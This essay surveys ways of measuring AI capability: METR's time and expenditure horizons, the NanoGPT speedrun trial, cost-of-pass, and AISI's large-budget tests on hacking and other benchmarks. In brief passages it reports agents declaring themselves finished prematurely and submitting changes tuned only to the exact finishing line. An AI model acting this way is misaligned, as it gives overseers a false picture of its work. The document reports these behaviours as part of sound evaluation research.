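Two later projects break general intelligence into parts and test each part. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. The list has ten equally weighted domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

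A total can hide a zero like that. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the domains for this reason. Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves warned that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

The evaluation had no limit on tokens or money. GPT-5 answered in "Auto" mode, in which OpenAI's software decides how long the model thinks. Time matters mainly in the speed domain, where a system has to be as fast as the average well-educated adult and needless thinking uses up the time allowed. A model that spent a week on every question would lose most of the 10 points for speed but could keep nearly all the others.

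Hendrycks and colleagues are also wary of workarounds they call "capability contortions", such as giving a model a huge context window to make up for its lack of long-term memory. They expected this to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Since then, scaffolds that keep notes in files have supported runs of that length. A system can therefore do long tasks despite a low memory score, although the models themselves may still lack long-term memory.

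DeepMind published a successor to the levels in March 2026, with Morris and Legg among its authors. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, attention, learning and reasoning, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Evaluators would test a system on private tasks for each faculty and plot its percentile among humans, which gives a profile instead of a single level.

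The human sample represents all adults with at least a secondary education, whereas the 2023 scale's sample was people skilled at the task. A system could therefore reach the 99th percentile in mathematical problem solving and still do worse than most mathematicians.

Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to test the whole system, including its tools. They admit that this oddly makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also want response speed measured across all the faculties, because a program that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. But they treat speed as a separate property and set no limit on computing or money. They require humans and machines to work under the same instructions, answer format and tools, but they don't list time among these conditions, so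 a system could earn the same percentile for reasoning whether its answers took a second or a week.

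## METR's time horizon and expenditure horizon

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed calling a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI has to beat them at tasks like recognizing objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at taking exams and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or writing a new operating system. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were already one-second AGIs and were close to being one-minute AGIs.

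Ngo limited only the humans' time. He left open how many copies of the AI may run and for how long. When a commenter objected, he replied that the point was to compare what AIs can do in any amount of time with what humans can do in a limited time. He expected the AI's budget to matter little, because a system that could do a task at all would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing. A run that costs $10,000 still uses a negligible share, but knowing this doesn't help a user with $10 work out what the system can do with that budget.

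### How METR measures a time horizon

Ngo's proposal did not include a test. METR built one for software work, and Thomas Kwa, Ben West and their colleagues describe the test in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR started with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours. METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on average on most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks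 with a continuous score, it set a pass mark at human level. For its eight-hour research tasks, this was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

The last step fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here t is the length of the task and p is the agent's chance of completing it. The fit gives each agent its own h and β. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means p falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

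A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. METR also reports 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter in the 2025 results. A system with a 50% horizon of ten hours might therefore have an 80% horizon of two hours. Because the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the same system would complete about 20% of tasks that take a person 50 hours.

Length explains only part of what makes a task hard for an AI. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed at another third, and its results on the rest varied from run to run.

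### What a ten-hour horizon means

The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, though people often think they measure how long the system can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up fewer things. An agent might therefore finish a ten-hour task in two hours. An agent could also run for ten hours and have a horizon of only 20 minutes, because most of its work didn't help complete the task.

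METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

The human in the definition is also new to the job. When METR tested people on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents succeeded at the rates predicted from the contractors' times. By that ratio, a task that takes a contractor ten hours would take the person who normally does it between half an hour and two hours.

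### Horizons in 2026

GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025, a doubling about every seven months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. She had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

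She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the task set, which left few tasks hard enough to show its limit. METR (2026) had enlarged the set in January to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. But only five of those 31 times came from timing people on the task, and the rest are estimates. On 8 May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

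In November METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remained exponential in some areas but models were weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

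Reanalyses of the older data suggest that the estimated trend is more robust than the estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried different ways of treating the human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

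Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal gains in ability either. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

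A harsher criticism is that the horizons don't carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies' task lengths reflect people who already know the code, METR's own factor of 5 to 18 would explain much of that gap. Messiness probably explains some of the rest, since METR found in 2025 that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Whatever the cause, a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks is weak evidence that an agent can do two days of a particular employee's work.

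### If there is no plateau

The formula for the time horizon has no term for the agent's budget. According to a METR note on capability metrics, Kwa, West and their colleagues gave models "sufficiently high token limits to reach a plateau in success rate". The exact limit doesn't matter if more tokens wouldn't change the success rate, but METR still checks after each evaluation that the model had enough tokens.

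Without a plateau, the horizon becomes a function of the budget, h(x). Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours at $10 per task, and the horizon doubles each time the budget rises tenfold. It then has a horizon of eight hours at $100 and 32 hours at $10,000, and all of these are correct. A chart of horizons against release dates could also rise simply because evaluators gave newer models higher limits. (The UK AI Security Institute has measured how far horizons move with the token limit.)

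METR acknowledged the gap in July 2026. It wrote that an unspecified budget matters little if agents stop improving at a cost well below that of human labor, but becomes important if they are still improving when they have cost as much as the human. One remedy, as with DeepMind's levels, is to set the agent's budget at what the human would cost.

### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) developed this idea into a new measure, the expenditure horizon. It needs two curves for the same problem, s_A(x) for the agent's score and s_H(x) for the human's, where x is the money spent. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as the human:

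x* = sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

The symbol "sup" means the upper limit of the set. Ideally, x includes everything either side pays for, such as wages, tokens and compute for experiments. The expenditure horizon also gets more information from each run than the time horizon does, because it uses the full score rather than only success or failure.

A crossing exists only if agents do better on small budgets and people do better on large ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains this pattern by comparing an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches but can't reach the high ones. This also explains why a company can't double its gains by running the agent twice, since the first run has already made the easy gains.

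Suppose, as an illustration, that the agent's score is 20 · log₁₀(x) and the human's is 40 · log₁₀(x) − 60, with x in dollars. The human needs about $32 to get above zero but then gains twice as many points from each tenfold increase in spending. The curves cross where

20 · log₁₀(x) = 40 · log₁₀(x) − 60, so log₁₀(x) = 3 and x = $1,000.

The expenditure horizon is $1,000, but a sensible buyer would stop paying the agent long before that. At $1,000 the agent produces exactly what a human would have produced for the same money, so the buyer has saved nothing. The human-relative saving at budget x is the cost of the human work that would match the agent's score, minus what the agent cost. METR writes its largest value as

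Δx = max {s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x}

where s_H⁻¹ converts a score into the human spending needed to reach it. In the example, human work that matches the agent costs √(1000x), and the saving is √(1000x) − x. It peaks at x = $250.

| Spent on the agent | Agent's score | Human work that matches it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20 | $100 | $90 |
| $100 | 40 | $316 | $216 |
| $250 | 48 | $500 | $250 |
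| $1,000 | 60 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 | 80 | $3,162 | −$6,838 |

The buyer should spend $250 on the agent and then switch to people. This assumes that the remaining improvements are then no harder for people than they would be after $500 of human work. Most users behave very differently, since someone who hears that the horizon is $1,000 might reasonably plan to spend $1,000.

If the agent becomes ten times cheaper, its score at budget x rises to 20 · log₁₀(10x), which is 20 points higher than before. The curves then cross at $10,000. The best point to switch moves to $2,500, where the agent matches $5,000 of human work. The agent has gained no new skills, and its time horizon, measured on a plateau, would not change.

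### The NanoGPT study

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants may change almost anything about the training, but they must use eight Nvidia H100 chips and reach a fixed level of prediction error. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

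METR based the human curve on what it cost people to produce those records. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their records took 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions. Those estimates were too low for the six known cases, so METR scaled them up and arrived at about 16 hours for each 1%. It valued the time at $150 an hour and rounded the result to $2,500 for each 1%. The rate stayed surprisingly steady while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

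For the agent curves, METR started six models from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had constant access to 32 H100 chips. The software pushed the agents to continue, because they often declare themselves finished before trying very hard. Whenever an agent claimed progress, staff reran its solution more than 40 times, because training times vary by chance.

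That check removed all the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a speedup of about 1.5% by the end of its run. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a speedup of about 1%. The newer models kept improving as their spending reached thousands of dollars, and their progress grew roughly with the logarithm of spending. But in five days, the best model produced only about as much as one or two human contributions.

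GPT-5.5 found from its logs that loading the data was slowing the program down, and rewrote that part. The contest's maintainer liked that change best. He described most of the other changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and rejected some that worked only because the agent had tuned them to the exact finishing line. He estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's was fit to adopt.

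The dollar values depend heavily on the human rate, which METR calls highly uncertain:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When human work is ten times as expensive, the horizon of Opus 4.8 is 120 times as long. The two models also switch order at the lowest rate. The $14,400 value exceeds the runs' spending limit, so it depends on extrapolating the agent's curve beyond the data.

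Other features of the study probably made the agents look worse than they were. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted much of that money, although it doubts that a more economical one would have changed the horizons dramatically. The agents started from Record 78, which already included some work by AI, so agents had already found some of the easy improvements. METR couldn't start from an older record because, in an earlier trial, the models remembered improvements that people had made since. The Decoder points out that the study left out the newest models of the time, including Claude Opus 5. The study also tested agents only on their own, and a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone.

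I would trust the direction of the result more than the dollar amounts.

### When the curves are nearly parallel

METR warns that the expenditure horizon is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. In the worked example, the human gains 40 points per tenfold increase in spending and the agent gains 20. If an evaluator overstates the agent's score by one point, the crossing moves by only 12%. If the agent instead gained 35 points per tenfold increase and the curves still crossed at $1,000, the same error would move the crossing by 58%. A tenfold fall in the agent's price would then move the crossing from $1,000 to $10 billion, which is too high to test or use.

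If the agent wins at every budget, there is no crossing and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. METR notes that if this happened across all frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated. Evaluators could still fix a score and compare the cost of reaching it with a human and with the agent. In the original example, a score of 40 costs $316 with a human and $100 with the agent, a ratio of about three. That ratio remains meaningful however good the agent gets, as long as people can also reach the score.

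### Cost-of-pass

Many problems have no partial score, because an answer is either right or wrong. For these, METR's note on metrics describes cost-of-pass, a measure that Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025. It is the cost C of one attempt divided by the chance R that the attempt succeeds:

v = C / R

If attempts are independent, cost-of-pass is the average cost of getting one correct answer. A model that costs 50 cents per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $5, and so does one that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. The frontier cost-of-pass for a problem is the lowest cost-of-pass among available models and human experts.

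The formula leaves out the cost of checking whether an answer is correct. If an expert charges $5 to check each attempt, a correct answer costs $55 on average from the cheap model and $11.25 from the expensive one. Where software can check answers for almost nothing, as in many programming tasks, the two models again cost about the same per correct answer.

Cost-of-pass can also make long runs look like a waste of money. Suppose a $10 run succeeds 20% of the time and a $100 run succeeds 60% of the time. The short run costs $50 per correct answer and the long one about $167, so a buyer who can check answers for free should repeat the short run if each attempt has a 20% chance of solving any given problem. But if the short run always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the others, repeating it is useless, and the long run may be the only way to solve some of the rest. GPT-5's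 results on two-hour tasks were a mixture of both cases.

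## The UK AI Security Institute's tests at large compute budgets

Measures such as the expenditure horizon need data on how a model performs at many budgets, which evaluators rarely collected before 2026. They capped the tokens, steps or dollars an agent could use, which kept tests affordable and comparable. Raising the cap for older models mainly increased the cost of testing, because those models lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes.

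In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, reported that this was no longer true of hacking. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual, with 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Models released in November 2025 kept improving at budgets where older models improved much less.

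A single run cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, but the tests required several attempts at each of many tasks. AISI warned that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it couldn't tell exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts, Payne and colleagues found the same pattern in longer attacks. They used cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into step by step. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and they saw no plateau.

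### Seven benchmarks under one set of rules

Hacking might be a special case, because an agent usually knows when it has broken in. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues therefore ran similar tests in other subjects for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested six models, released by OpenAI and Anthropic between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also reused AISI's results from two cyber tests, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. One cyber test is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent proves it has broken into a small system by finding hidden text. The other is The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.

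Every model in the main experiment worked in the same simple scaffold, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The models' context windows are much smaller than that, so whenever the text in use passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model, a technique called context compaction. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. The software reported whether each answer was right in half of the runs and replied only "Your answer has been saved" in the rest. Each model made five attempts at each task under each condition.

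McFadyen and colleagues compared the scores at their own caps with the scores at the budgets that other evaluators typically use:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | About 1 |
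| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | About 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | About 6 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | About 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but from just 37% more tokens. If the score kept rising at that rate, a tenfold increase would add nine points, more than on Humanity's Last Exam. That is a large extrapolation from a small increase in budget, but the gains at lower budgets make it believable. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 AISI post that draws on the same work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Evaluators of software agents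 already use fairly large budgets, so they miss less capability than evaluators of mathematics do.

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as nearly flat if it is gaining less than 1 point per tenfold increase at the cap. This means that the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. By this standard, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, and all ten of the models that took the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept going. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did find plateaus in every release period it examined for *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, though the largest useful budget grew over time.)

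On HealthBench, the clear exception, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that a model can check its own work by running a program or trying out an attack, but can't check medical advice this way in a test. This can't be the whole explanation, since the models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam either and still gained 12 points. McFadyen and colleagues suggest the models may have lacked the necessary medical knowledge, the AI judge may have been unable to reward better answers, or the scaffold may have been poorly suited to the task.

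### What counts as a success

The tests used generous scoring, counting a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission instead, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that reached a correct answer kept it. A small pilot suggested that another model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by picking the best submission.

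Telling a model whether its answer was right also made a large difference on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying every option. But a person who asks a new question has no answer key, so the result with feedback is more realistic for programming, where a test suite can provide the feedback, or for proofs that software can check.

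The institute also compared one long run with ten runs that each got a tenth of the tokens, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. An attempt at a hard mathematical problem needs many tokens to make progress, so splitting the budget too early leaves all ten attempts unfinished. The three newest models in the FrontierMath test did worse with ten runs than with one. On every benchmark, the benefit of splitting tended to shrink with newer models, probably because they make better use of a long run.

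### What newer models gain

A higher score at a large budget can come from solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more often, or solving them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured the three separately, leaving out The Last Ones because it is a single task. They call solving new tasks "reach", and count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two separate runs solved it, so that one lucky run doesn't count.

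Reach grew with newer models on all six remaining benchmarks, most on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks. Reliability, the share of runs that solve a task within reach, improved on all of them except HealthBench. Newer models needed fewer tokens per solution on four of the benchmarks, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The newly solvable tasks tend to be hard, so a test with a small compute budget can miss much of the progress from one model to the next.

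These results are averages. According to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A company that switches to a newer model could find that it fails more often at a task the company relies on, even with a large compute budget. The FrontierMath results also rest on only 12 problems, all public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

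### How the cap changes the time horizon

AISI had capped models at 2.5 million tokens per task when tracking their hacking ability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, measures this ability by the 80% time horizon. Under the cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI knew that the cap made models look weaker than they were, but kept it partly because the newest models solved so many tasks without it that AISI could not calculate their horizons.

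In July AISI compared horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and at the frontier the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. METR suggests elasticity, the ratio of two logarithmic changes, as a way to describe returns that don't level off. The budget here grew twentyfold and the horizons grew six- or sevenfold, so the elasticity is

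log 6 / log 20 ≈ 0.60 for the one model, and log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65 at the frontier.

In other words, each doubling of the budget made the horizon a little over 50% longer.

Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also made progress appear faster. The trend across models released over the previous year became about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from a large budget. A quantity that doubles every 4.7 months grows nearly sixfold in a year. With a 60% steeper trend, the quantity would double every 2.9 months and grow about seventeenfold.

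The direction of this effect is much better established than the 14-hour figure. In May, the longest task in the set took a human 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. The 14-hour estimate is longer than any of these tasks, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

### Tokens and human working time

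A fixed token cap limits long tasks more than short ones, because a job that takes a person longer usually requires an agent to read more files, run more commands and correct more errors. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, an agent may have enough for several full attempts at a ten-minute task, while it runs out partway through a twenty-hour task. The evaluator then records a failure that a larger budget might have turned into a success. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens.

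To measure the relationship, AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. The minimum followed a power law,

x = a · tᵇ

where x is the number of tokens, t is the human working time, a is a constant and b is between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. With b = 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. With b = 0.7 it needs about five times as many.

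The Last Ones can serve as a fixed point for a rough conversion. If 20 hours of human work correspond to 30 million tokens, the two exponents give these minimum budgets:

| Human working time | Tokens if b = 1.0 | Tokens if b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 25,000 | 210,000 |
| 1 hour | 1.5 million | 3.7 million |
| 20 hours | 30 million | 30 million |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 60 million | 49 million |

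AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The first two figures roughly match the table, but the third is much higher. A working week is 40 times as long as an hour, so with an exponent of at most 1 it should need at most 40 times the tokens. A week-long task would therefore need a billion tokens only if an hour-long task needed 25 million. AISI's higher figure may reflect how many tokens agents actually use on week-long tasks rather than the fewest they could use. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

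By the same conversion, a cap of 2.5 million tokens should rule out tasks that take a person more than about half an hour (with b = 0.7) or an hour and 40 minutes (with b = 1). These limits are too low for the best models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks in every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, though each would take an expert eight hours or more. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and newer models may keep lowering the minimum number of tokens a task needs.

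Models also fail at long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens. If running out were the only cause, a budget 20 times as large would have made the time horizon at least 20 times as long, but AISI found that it became six or seven times as long.

The exponent also matters for the economics. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI bills are rising: models are doing larger tasks, which would also have cost more with a human, or the cost of AI is rising relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second makes AI less competitive with people. If the exponent is 1 or below, the minimum number of tokens per hour of human work stays the same or falls as tasks get longer, which is the more favourable case for AI.

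AISI tested the relationship only in hacking and software. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) looked for a similar relationship in mathematics. Project Euler is a website that publishes problems to solve with mathematics and programming, and records how soon after publication each user submits the right answer. Holmes and Schmitt used the five fastest human times for each of 50 problems and compared them with 3,840 attempts by AI systems. They divided all the tokens a model used on a problem, including those in failed attempts, by the number of correct answers.

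The institute tested an idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had suggested that the work machines need grows much faster with difficulty than the work people need. If so, the number of tokens a system uses would grow as human working time raised to an exponent above 1. For 20 of 25 systems, the exponent was below 1. It was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.64 for GPT-5.4, 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.81 for GPT-5.2. At GPT-5.4's exponent, a problem that takes people ten times as long takes about 4.4 times as many tokens.

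This is useful support for AISI, but it doesn't settle the question for hard mathematics. Holmes and Schmitt kept only the problems that a model solved at least half the time, which leaves out those where it would have searched longest. When they lowered the threshold to a quarter, GPT-5.4's exponent rose from 0.64 to 0.75. The human times are also rough, because they are measured from when the website publishes a problem, not from when someone begins to work on it.

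### Compute extrapolation

None of these tests explains why some models can use 50 million tokens productively when their predecessors could not. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought's newsletter, James Tillman (2026) offers a possible mechanism. Models learn to reason by practising on tasks during training, and each practice task uses a limited amount of compute. A model might learn to use longer reasoning only up to the lengths it practised, so if it practised with at most 100,000 tokens, a million would be no better. Or it might learn habits, such as checking results and returning to abandoned ideas, that keep helping at lengths beyond those it practised. Tillman calls this second possibility compute extrapolation.

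He measures it from a training budget N, chosen so that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. He doesn't use the single largest task because one outlier would distort the result. If nearly every task used the same amount of compute and one used 10,000 times as much, the model would have learned very little from that one. (Even the 99% rule ignores this outlier only if there were about a million ordinary tasks, since otherwise the outlier would make up more than 1% of the total.)

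Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the improvement beyond N with the improvement that the earlier part of the curve predicts. If f is the curve fitted to budgets up to N, the slope p at a larger budget x is the number for which

actual score = f(N) + p · [f(x) − f(N)].

If a model scores 50% at N and has been gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in budget, the fitted curve predicts a gain of 20 points at 100 times the training budget. With a slope of 1, the model gains all 20 points and scores 70%. With a slope of 0.5, it gains 10 and scores 60%, and with a slope of 0, it stays at 50%. If the slope is 0.5 but the ceiling is 20, the improvement stops at 20 times the training budget, after about 6.5 points, and a further fivefold increase in budget adds nothing.

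Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had little or no compute extrapolation, and that companies began to master it only within the year before he wrote, perhaps only in some subjects. He expects higher ceilings in mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognize small steps forward. AISI's results fit this, since scores rose steeply with compute in hacking but stayed flat in medical conversations. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that being able to check its work helps a model at any length of inference, whatever it practised in training.

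Outsiders can't easily separate the two accounts because AI companies don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training. If a company trained a model on tasks of 100 million tokens, AISI's 50-million-token runs involved no extrapolation. A steep curve for a new model could mean that it generalizes better, or just that its developer trained it on longer tasks. Context compaction adds to the difficulty because the model continues from a text of ordinary length after each summary, so a run of 50 million tokens may consist of hundreds of stretches that each resemble its training.

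*FC-SWE* (2026) describes a software agent that learned to use the record of a failed attempt when it tried again. In training, the agent had at most two attempts per task, a kind of limit that is rarely made public. In testing, its success rate kept rising beyond that limit, from 52.8% after two attempts to 70.7% after eleven, with smaller gains towards the end.

Part of that rise comes from extra attempts rather than learning, since any agent that can stop at its first success will do better with more tries. The same model without the special training reached 61.1% after eleven attempts, and a version with a more standard form of reinforcement learning reached 67.3%. The specially trained agent led both at more than five times its training budget, which is modest evidence that a learned skill can carry over to longer work. That multiple is still far below the factors of 1,000 or more that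 Tillman considers possible.

### How large a budget is large enough

AISI's response is to look for what it calls minimum informative budgets. An evaluator would raise the budget until no further tasks become solvable. A low score at a smaller budget may reflect only the cap, not the model's ability. On the capture-the-flag tasks, even 50 million tokens was probably too little, because all ten models were still improving at that budget and AISI reports that the latest ones scored higher with 100 million or more.

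Irregular proposes another guide, the cost per success, which is essentially the same measure as cost-of-pass. It starts high because small budgets produce few successes, and falls as longer runs succeed. Eventually it rises again, as the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. An evaluator gets the most successes for the money at the low point. But that budget can be well below the one at which the hardest tasks become solvable, so an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do would have to spend more.

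Since the most informative tests are expensive, AISI is also trying to forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs. Partial scores should help. Below 30 million tokens, no model completes the full attack in The Last Ones, but the number of steps completed out of 32 already shows which models are getting further. Forecasters would still have to guess where the curve of performance against budget bends, because a fit to results at small budgets can't show that.

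Many published results don't state the compute budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported scores on their benchmarks or described how to run them, and found that 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

Raising the budget also provides no more information once a model solves everything in the test. AISI has replaced its cyber ranges with harder ones several times since Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

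## Long runs on open mathematical problems

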